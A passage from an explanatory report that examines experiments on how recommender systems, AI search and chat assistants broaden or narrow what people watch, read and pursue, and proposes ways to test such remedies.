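In live tests, the method showed people more videos from unfamiliar clusters than any of the existing recommenders. People responded to its suggestions about as well as to those from recommenders that stick to known interests. More people also watched videos from many different clusters within a week, but total watch time rose too, so some of the increase may come only from people watching more. A week is also too short to tell a new interest from a passing look.

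Other parts of the system can limit how often people see what exploration finds. In the 2026 live test of interest labels written by a language model, Wang and colleagues found that videos for newly proposed interests appeared about 41% less often than videos for interests people already had. When they did appear, people were about 14% more likely to watch them. The paper suggests that ranking models are poor at surfacing unfamiliar content. The higher watch rate fits that explanation, but it could also mean that the ranking model showed only the best of the new videos.

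### Nudging the software or the person

A remedy can change what the recommender suggests, or it can try to persuade the person to choose differently. Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024), in *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, compared the two approaches. They recruited 2,142 American adults who used YouTube more than once a week and had them run a browser extension for four weeks. In the first week the extension only recorded what people saw and watched.

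For the next two weeks, one group's extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes while the browser was open, which added news to the person's watch history. Every four videos included one from a left-leaning channel, two from centrist channels and one from a right-leaning channel. A second group saw a banner about the benefits of following the news, with a link to YouTube's news section. The control group's YouTube was unchanged. The table shows the share of videos from news channels for the 1,188 people who watched enough to be included.

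| Group | Recommended, week 1 | Recommended, weeks 2–3 | Watched, week 1 | Watched, weeks 2–3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background videos | 7.9% | 16.4% | 4.5% | 18.7% |
| Banner | 8.9% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| Control | 8.3% | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.6% |

Changing the recommendations changed what people watched, but the banner had no detectable effect. The background videos also moved the political slant of the recommendations towards the centre. People did not use YouTube less, and the extra news had no measurable effect on their political participation, the accuracy of their beliefs or their hostility to the other party.

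In week four, after the background videos had stopped, news still made up 8.7% of what this group watched, nearly double the starting share. This doesn't show that people had acquired a taste for news, because news also made up 19% of their recommendations. Oddly, news viewing fell by half while news recommendations did not fall at all. People may have tired of the news, but anyone who repeats the experiment should check that no background video counts as the person's own viewing.

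Yu and colleagues decided that people should see more news. They defend this by comparing an ordinary feed to serving people only ice cream and cake because that is what they ask for. The comparison is easier to accept for election news than for hobbies, because nobody can say which hobbies Dana ought to have.

Lighter prompts can have some effect if they help people choose among titles already on the screen. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports a five-week test with tens of millions of members of a video service, some of whom saw short explanations of why the service had recommended a title. The explanations shifted viewing by 0.2% towards titles the member had not watched before. Like the count of distinct titles at Netflix, this measure doesn't show whether people watched more kinds of title.

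Prompts can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* describes a 2022 experiment on a Chinese short-video platform with over 400 million daily users. For about a week, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos of celebrities telling viewers to go to bed for a random tenth of users. It stopped for each person once one had appeared. Use during those hours rose by 14.75% in this group, and eight weeks later it was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

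The mix of recommendations also changed over those eight weeks, with the share of games about 4% larger than in the control group and the share of books about 2% smaller. The paper attributes this to people's responses revealing an interest in celebrities that the software had underestimated, which led it to promote related categories. That explanation is plausible but unproven, because the share of celebrity videos itself rose by only 0.6%, and people who stay up later may simply watch different things. The experiment also didn't measure whether each person's mix became broader or narrower. Measuring only until the campaign ended would have missed how long its effects lasted.

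### A broad row and a slider

Sun and colleagues tested two new interfaces on MovieLens with 1,859 active users for six weeks in late 2022. They had sorted the site's films into 24 clusters using tags such as mood and theme. One group got an extra row of broad recommendations at the top of the home page. The row led to pages of 24 films, one from each cluster. Another group got the row plus a five-level slider that set how many clusters the films came from, with about five at level 1, fifteen at level 3 and all 24 at level 5. The control group's site did not change.

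Although the lists widened, the researchers reported no significant difference between the groups in the variety of films people rated. The test could have missed a moderate change, because people rated only about 6 to 13 films each on average during the experiment. They also moved the slider less than once each on average. The slider's narrow end, level 1, was also flawed. The program started from the cluster with the most ratings across the whole site, so someone who wanted more of their own favourite kind of film might not get it there.

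Other results depended on how broad people's rating histories were. Among users with narrow histories, those who had used the slider version opened more film pages per visit than the control group in the three months after the slider was removed (2.4 against 1.7). Among users with broad histories, those with the slider saved fewer films to watch later while it was available (0.69 per visit against 1.03). Sun and colleagues made dozens of such comparisons, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

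The treatment of the control group is worth copying. Its members received a notice that their top picks might look different, although nothing had changed. In the survey afterwards, those with broad histories rated the unchanged site 3.5 out of 5 for showing a broader set of films than before, and 3.5 for satisfaction with the changes. People with broad histories who did get a new interface gave scores only 0.1 to 0.2 higher. Without the notice, a tester might have credited the interface with an effect that came from announcing a change.

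### Letting people steer

People who are bored with a feed often cannot say what they would prefer. In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, Xie and Qi (2026) interviewed twelve daily users of Chinese content apps. All twelve found their feeds repetitive, and nine had wanted something different but could not say what. One marked posts "not interested" and got more posts from the same category.

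Xie and Qi, who work for the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, built a program that starts a conversation with the user. After someone has scrolled through about twenty items, it offers to describe their feed, for example as 75% food and fashion. It lists three or four directions to click on, asks at most one follow-up question, and then replaces 20–30% of the items at each refresh. In a laboratory study with 28 people, those who used the program explored 7.4 categories on average, and most of them typed nothing. Those who had to start a chat themselves explored 4.1. But the program itself adds new categories to the feed, so part of this difference is by design. One session is also too short to tell whether anyone kept a new interest.

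Conversation may help people appreciate unfamiliar things as well as find them. In Moribe and Ushiama's *Beyond Serendipity* (2026), fourteen people exchanged songs with AI partners and built playlists with them. Participants rated a partner with tastes close to their own higher for widening their interests than one without defined tastes (5.21 against 4.43), which they found too accommodating. A partner with distant tastes did no better on average, though a few people strongly preferred it. The study is small and relies on what people said straight afterwards.

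Sliders for individual topics give people more control but take more effort. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, tested them on political news with 102 Americans recruited in 2021. Each participant voted thirty articles up or down, which took about an hour. Half could also see the interests and political leanings that the system had inferred for eleven topics, and change these with sliders.

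The sliders gave people more influence. Among those whose recommendations were moderately or very partisan at the start, extremeness fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 2 with the sliders and changed little without them. Among those who started with the least partisan articles, extremeness rose by 0.15 with the sliders and fell slightly without them. But the variety of political positions, measured by entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, fell almost equally with the sliders (0.17) and without them (0.16).

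The design of the sliders probably contributed. Each one set the average position of the articles, which doesn't measure breadth. The partisan scores in the YouTube bot experiment had the same limitation. Someone who moved a slider to the centre to escape a one-sided feed could end up with only centrist articles and less variety. A control meant to increase breadth should let people set how widely the articles' positions are spread.

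People are also bad at judging how varied their feed is. In a study by Liu and colleagues, participants without sliders mostly agreed that they had seen diverse views, but agreed much less after seeing a chart of the articles' political positions.

By late 2026 large platforms offered controls of this kind. In October Facebook introduced a chatbot that lets people add or remove interests (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). In November Meta published an explainer on opting in or out of topics (Hutchinson, *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, 2026). Instagram has topic controls, and TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters. A request such as "more beginner accordion, and fewer match highlights after ten" is much easier to write than to set with sliders. But it doesn't help Dana if the platform's categories don't separate beginner lessons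 from concerts.

### When requests and clicks disagree

Suppose Dana asks on Monday for less football, then watches three football reels on Tuesday. The software now has conflicting evidence about what she wants. Trattner (2026) points out in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* that Meta combines written instructions with its existing signals, which leaves people unsure how long an instruction will last.

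A request can wear off quickly if the software treats it as one more signal. Suppose the platform counts "less football" as twenty skipped football videos, and each football reel Dana watches cancels one skip. At three reels an evening, the request has no effect after a week, even though Dana never withdrew it and saw those reels only because the platform was still recommending them.

A platform has reasons not to follow a user's request every time, since people change their minds, describe their wishes badly and forget settings they made months ago. Someone who excluded football during a bad season may want it back for the final. But a tired person's click on a recommended video is weak evidence of a change of mind. Searching for football or subscribing to a club's channel is much stronger evidence. A platform could ask "Do you want football back?" after deliberate actions like these, and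 leave the setting unchanged after passive viewing.

Trattner proposes that a pause or removal should stay in force for its stated period unless the person changes it, while a request to "show less" could adapt to the person's behaviour. The platform should also explain what it will show instead. These rules would suit people who want to be held to a decision, and others could choose "show less". However, the platform would sometimes withhold videos people would have enjoyed.

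To test whether a correction lasts, a tester can give a set of accounts the same football-heavy history, exclude football on half of them, and have all of them watch any football they still come across. Counting football videos each week shows how fast the exclusion weakens, if it does. The tester should also check that accordion videos and subscribed channels remain, because a control that removes too much could narrow the page further. With real users, the tester can ask after a month whether they still stand by their request, without showing them what they have watched since.

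### Recommenders that work towards a goal

Instead of adjusting topics, a person could tell the recommender what they want to achieve. Tutoring programs work this way, and so do some programs for planning trips and medical care. Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, propose a common theory for them, based on the mathematics that engineers use to steer machines towards a target. In its simplest form,

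x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t),

where x is the person's state, u is what the system recommends, A describes how the state changes without help, and B describes the effect of the recommendations.

Suppose accordion skill runs from 0 to 10, would fall by a tenth each week without practice, and rises by half a point with every lesson. Someone at 4 who takes two lessons will be at 0.9 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 4.6 a week later. The program compares possible sequences of lessons over the next few weeks and looks for the one with the lowest total penalty, which rises with the distance from the target and with the number of recommendations. It uses this plan to offer a short list from which the person picks, then updates its estimate and plans again.

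Such a system could have shown Dana the next accordion lesson on a Tuesday when a recommender trained to predict clicks would have offered football. But real learning is less regular than this, and the program needs good estimates of A and B. It also needs a measure of progress that is meaningful outside the program, because if it counts completed lessons, it may recommend short, easy ones. A tester should ask a music teacher to assess how well people play, without telling the teacher who used the system.

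A fixed goal can confine people. The formula penalizes distance from the target at every step, so a tune that Dana would love but that teaches nothing new counts as a wasted step. If Dana's goal was to play a waltz at a friend's wedding, the program may keep recommending it after the wedding. The harm could be greater in education. A pupil who says at fourteen that they want to be an engineer might get excellent mathematics lessons, then find at seventeen that they lack the languages or history to pursue something else.

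Schaffter and colleagues note that this kind of planning can accommodate constraints, which could be used to limit the problem. The designer could require that three of every ten suggestions serve none of the stated goals, give each goal an end date, and have the program ask again on that date. To check for confinement, a tester can estimate the person's capability for several other goals, including ones they have not chosen, before and after using the program. The stated goal should become easier to attain without the others becoming much harder.

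### An acceptance test

A platform can test any of these remedies the same way. It randomly assigns people to the remedy or to the existing system, gives both groups the same announcement, and measures them before, during and after the test. The pass marks below are invented examples for Dana's site. A tester should set pass marks before the test and adapt them to the harm in question.

| Question | What to measure | Example of a pass |
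|---|---|---|
| Did consumption widen as well as the list? | Effective number of topics in equal samples of videos shown and videos watched | Both are at least 0.3 higher than in the control group |
| Did new interests last after the change was withdrawn? | Topics watched and goals pursued, after both groups return to the same recommender and feed | At least a third of the gain in viewing remains after three months |
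| Can users reach more? | Whether people can bring back a dropped topic with steps they would think of themselves | The share who can is 10 percentage points higher |
| Are people more satisfied on reflection? | Answers several weeks later about whether the mix served what they care about | More people say yes than in the control group |
| What did it cost? | Return visits, time spent finding something, effort, and topics that lost exposure | Return visits fall by less than 1%, and no stated goal loses half its videos |

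The common feed in the second row matters because a recommender that still uses people's histories would keep showing the treated group more varied pages, as happened in the YouTube experiment. Detecting lasting effects also requires a larger test, because detecting a third of the original gain takes nine times as many people as detecting all of it.

The questions detect different failures. Random videos can widen a list without giving Dana any more control over it, so they may pass half of the first row and fail the third. A list calibrated to last month's viewing could please people without widening what they see. A platform could also widen viewing by hiding what people like best, which the question in the fourth row should reveal. The tester should ask that question away from the site and some time later, because an answer given mid-session may mostly reflect whether the last video was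 good.

None of the experiments described here answers all five questions. Yu and colleagues measured viewing, use of the site and after-effects for one week, but not whether people could reach more. Sun and colleagues followed people for three months and asked about satisfaction, but had only ratings to show what people watched.

A remedy that passes some rows and fails others may still be worth keeping, depending on why narrowing was a concern. If the aim is for voters to see election coverage, offering more options fails if nobody watches them. If the aim is to let Dana return to the accordion, it is enough that the lessons come back when Dana asks for them, even if Dana watches football all winter.

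## Applying the measures to AI search and chat assistants

Suppose Dana skips the home page and asks a chat assistant how to start learning the accordion. The assistant writes a short guide, names two courses and offers to draw up a practice plan. Unlike a recommender, even a generative one, it doesn't have to choose from a fixed catalogue of items. It also has a request in Dana's own words, so it relies less on guesses from past behaviour. The practice plan it offers may become Dana's next goal.

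### Adapting the measures

Exposure is harder to count when the system shows one text instead of a list. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025), Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues therefore measure the diversity of an answer's sources separately from the diversity of its content. For example, a guide to the accordion could cover five topics but take them all from one shop's website. The AI search systems they tested often covered about as many topics as Google's ordinary results, but the diversity of their sources varied a lot.

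The same question can also produce different answers. *Ask Again* (2026) repeated identical questions and compared the websites cited in the answers. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared 54% of their combined websites, compared with 38% for Gemini and 85% for Perplexity. A tester should therefore ask each question many times. The tester can then average the breadth of the single answers to estimate how broad a range someone who asks once will see, and pool all the answers to measure the breadth of what the system could have shown them.

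The natural baseline for an AI answer is a page of ordinary search results for the same question. Comparing searches that produce an AI answer with searches that don't is much less informative, because the two groups tend to be different kinds of search. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that Google added an AI summary for 95% of queries in a set of requests for simple explanations, but only 17% of shopping queries.

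Clicks are a poor measure of consumption here, since people can read an answer without opening anything. A request is better evidence of a goal, but one request may not be enough. *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a collection of conversations with a median of eight turns, notes that people's intentions change during a conversation. The tester should therefore code goals for whole conversations, again keeping suggested goals separate.

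Reachability needs the biggest change, because without a catalogue a tester can't compute the share of items a user can reach. Dana can get an accordion lesson by asking for one, but people are limited by what they know to ask for. A tester could give volunteers a broad aim, record their requests, and count how many options from a list drawn up beforehand appear in the answers. Goal-attainment power is easier to adapt, because volunteers can pursue the same goals with and without the assistant.

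In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) found that people searched fewer kinds of event with only a chat assistant than with visible menus. They asked 362 people to choose a live event in New York from a catalogue of about 4,000, and gave some of them a chance of winning tickets. People with menus for dates and types of event searched an average of 1.87 of the three broad categories (music, sports, and arts and theatre), compared with 1.62 for those with both menus and a chat assistant and 1.10 for those with only the assistant. The assistant-only group also made about twice as many requests for things the catalogue didn't contain as the menu-only group. Among people with no particular event in mind, those with only the assistant valued their chosen event about $16 less than those with menus.

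The comparison of categories searched puts the assistant at a slight disadvantage, because opening another category takes one click on a menu but a new request in a chat. Allu and Kagan acknowledge this, and they treat the link between searching fewer categories and placing a lower value on the event as a correlation. Replacing the language model with a newer one made no detectable difference, but the model only worded the replies, and the software that found the events stayed the same.

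### More varied and more alike at the Washington Post

*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment that the *Washington Post* ran for 38 days in October and November 2024. The newspaper assigned 37,561 readers to one of two groups when they first searched its site. The control group saw a ranked list of articles, and the treatment group saw the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles from the same archive.

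The researchers divided the news into 58 topics and called the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group "shared". They counted each displayed answer as one opened article and gave it the average topic mix of the articles it cited.

| | Without AI answers | With AI answers |
|---|---|---|
| Consumption of shared topics, in articles per reader | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Consumption of other topics, in articles per reader | 0.69 | 1.34 |
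| Effective number of topics per reader | 4.58 | 5.55 |
| Effective number of topics across all readers | 44.4 | 46.4 |
| Effective number per reader, opened articles only | 4.58 | 4.61 |

Readers got 69% more content on shared topics, so the amount they had in common rose. But they got 95% more on everything else, so shared topics fell from about 50% to 46% of the total.

Two readers' mixes of topics can also become more similar while each grows more varied. Suppose one person reads only about an election and another only about football. AI answers then add a storm and a museum opening for the first person, and the same storm and a tax dispute for the second. If each person divides their attention equally among their topics, both go from one topic to three, with the storm in common, and the effective number of topics across the pair rises from 2 to 4.8.

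The increase in overlap is smaller than it appears. The average similarity between two readers' topic mixes rose from 0.026 without AI answers to 0.068 with them, but this average counts a pair as zero if either reader consumed nothing that the researchers could classify. About 60% of control readers and 89% of treatment readers had some classifiable consumption. Among pairs in which both did, similarity works out to about 0.070 without AI answers and 0.086 with them, a rise of roughly a fifth.

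The finding that individuals read more broadly depends on counting a displayed answer as something the reader consumed. When only opened articles are counted, the groups did not differ significantly. Readers probably read some of the answers, since time on search pages rose by 58%. But the answers made up 42% of the treatment group's measured consumption and only about 6% of the words in what that group was shown or opened. Exposure clearly broadened, but the evidence that individuals read more broadly is weaker.

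The size of the gain also varies with the method. It was 0.97 topics in the main analysis, 0.61 when an answer counted as half an article, 4.22 when the software classified the text of the answers instead of the cited articles, and 0.32 with a refitted topic model. Every version shows broadening, so a tester can rely on the direction more than on any one figure.

Selection is also a problem, as it was in Spotify's podcast test. The individual figures cover only people with at least two articles or answers, who made up 61% of the treatment group but 30% of the control group. Lee and colleagues found the same gain when they sampled two items per reader, which rules out volume as the explanation but doesn't make the two sets of readers comparable.

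### What people ask ChatGPT

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Searchable to Non-Searchable*, studied 234,839 conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 to 2025. They trained a classifier that labelled 79% of requests non-searchable, meaning that a search engine could not plausibly have answered them. Many of these requests were for images, fiction, role-play or editing, so people often wanted something made rather than information. The classifier labelled a request searchable only if it was at least 90% confident, so it probably labelled some borderline requests non-searchable.

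The conversations came from WildChat, a public dataset collected by offering free access to ChatGPT's models. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found that WildChat's users are unusually proficient and that many of its later prompts follow identical templates, as if a program had sent them. Simple factual questions fell from 32% to 17% of WildChat conversations over the period they studied, but still made up 49% of conversations on Microsoft's Bing Copilot in September 2024. The 79% figure is therefore weak evidence about users of AI assistants in general.

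To measure diversity, Yu and colleagues turned each request into an embedding, found the centre of each group, and took the distance from the centre to the farthest request. That distance was 1.083 for requests a search engine could not answer and 1.042 for the rest. A single odd request can determine this measure, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. When the researchers left out the most extreme 5%, they reported the same figure, 1.0329, for both groups. Their claim that the requests beyond search cover a broader space therefore rests mainly on the extremes, along with a comparison of topics.

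For the searchable requests, the researchers compared ChatGPT's answers with Google's top five results. Google's results scored 1.052 and ChatGPT's answers 1.027. Google scored higher in most topics, but ChatGPT scored higher in creative ones. These scores measure collective diversity, or how widely texts about many different questions vary. We can't tell from them whether one person who asks about a medicine will read about fewer treatments. ChatGPT's consistent style may also make its answers look more alike than web pages by thousands of different writers.

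The paper also reports a feedback loop, in which the diversity of an answer predicts the diversity of the person's next question. An answer one standard deviation more diverse preceded a question that was 0.5% more diverse, after allowing for the diversity of the current question. But the "diversity" of a single message is only how unusual it is, measured by its distance from the centre of all messages. If Dana asks about accordion reeds, the answer will be unusual, and so will a follow-up question about reeds, even if the answer didn't affect Dana's curiosity.

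An observational study like this can show that one thing predicts another, but it can't control for what the person already intended to ask. A randomised test could give people who ask the same question either a narrow or a broad answer of the same length, then count the topics they raise next. The finding that questions became 4.6% less diverse by the seventieth turn has a different weakness, because the data for that turn come only from very long conversations, which may differ from shorter ones.

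### The same users over time

Studies that follow individuals have produced conflicting results on whether people use assistants for more purposes over time. Hicke and Tomlinson followed 11,905 Bing Copilot users for up to six months in 2024. They divided each person's active days into quarters and counted the kinds of task and subject in each. Both counts fell by roughly 10 to 30% between the first quarter and the last, though using equal samples of conversations from each quarter would make the comparison fairer. In WildChat, however, the less active users explored more over time.

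*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of the Copilot result. The study used ChatGPT histories donated by 300 people, some dating back to the end of 2022. The entropy of each person's topics rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, equivalent to a rise from 2.7 to 5.5 topics if the entropy uses natural logarithms. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, so the sample leaves out people who tried ChatGPT and soon gave up. The entropy would also rise if people used ChatGPT more in later months.

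Neither study shows whether people's goals changed. Someone who used to look up symptoms on Google and now asks ChatGPT adds health to the log without gaining a new interest. Stable wording isn't good evidence about goals either. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) found that people settle on a few ways of phrasing requests within a handful of conversations, but use them for a much wider variety of tasks.

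Karnam and colleagues also found that the share of conversations in which people took up at least one of the assistant's suggestions rose from about 11% to almost 50%. This is the best evidence so far that assistants influence what people do next, but it doesn't show that they replace people's goals. The measure includes cases where the assistant asked for missing information and the person supplied it. If Dana asks for a practice plan and the assistant asks how much time Dana has, answering counts as taking up a suggestion, even though the question serves Dana's goal.

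### Whether assistants support people's own goals

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) counts such clarifying questions in an assistant's favour. It has 3,000 tests of six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries. One language model writes each request as a simulated user, and another scores the reply out of ten, subtracting points for specified faults. In one test, a student asks for help understanding a statistical result but asks not to be told the answer. A reply that asked guiding questions scored 10, and one that simply explained the result scored 0.

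Across 25 models, support for agency was low to moderate and varied a lot between companies and behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. The test of that behaviour comes closest to measuring whether an assistant narrows users' goals. In it, a simulated user must choose between an unusual value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and something conventional, such as money. The assistant loses points if it steers the user towards the conventional option.

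Sturgeon and colleagues call the benchmark a diagnostic tool and discourage using it as a leaderboard or an objective measure of agency. For example, an experienced user may prefer a quick answer over a clarifying question. Each test also covers only one reply to a simulated person, so the results can't show whether real people end up with fewer goals. A tester could extend the method by having a simulated user mention the accordion, the election and football in one conversation, then checking over the next fifty turns whether the assistant still helps with all three or keeps returning to the easiest.

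### Scientists who use AI

In science, published papers leave a record of what people chose to work on. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model identified 310,957 that used AI methods. The researchers then turned papers into embeddings, drew batches of AI and non-AI papers, and measured the "knowledge extent" of each batch, roughly the diameter of the space it covers. (Yu and colleagues based their distance measure on this study.)

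The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. Their entropy, which depends less on a few extreme papers, was also lower. The difference in extent appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Hao and colleagues attribute it largely to AI being easiest to use where data is plentiful. Scientists who used AI also published about three times as many papers as those who didn't.

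The study compared batches of papers by many people, so it doesn't show that AI narrows an individual scientist's interests. Each scientist could have taken up new topics while all of them moved towards the same data-rich ones. Papers that share any method, such as electron microscopy, may also cover a narrower range of topics than the rest of science, so a fairer baseline would be papers that use another new method. Most of the AI in the study was older than chat assistants, and the researchers call their results for language models preliminary.

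To test whether AI narrows what individual scientists study, a researcher could compare each scientist's topics before and after their first paper using AI with those of similar scientists who adopted AI later. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of design to study how people's web browsing changes when they start using language models. This design has the same weakness as the iTunes study, because scientists may adopt AI when they have already decided to change direction.
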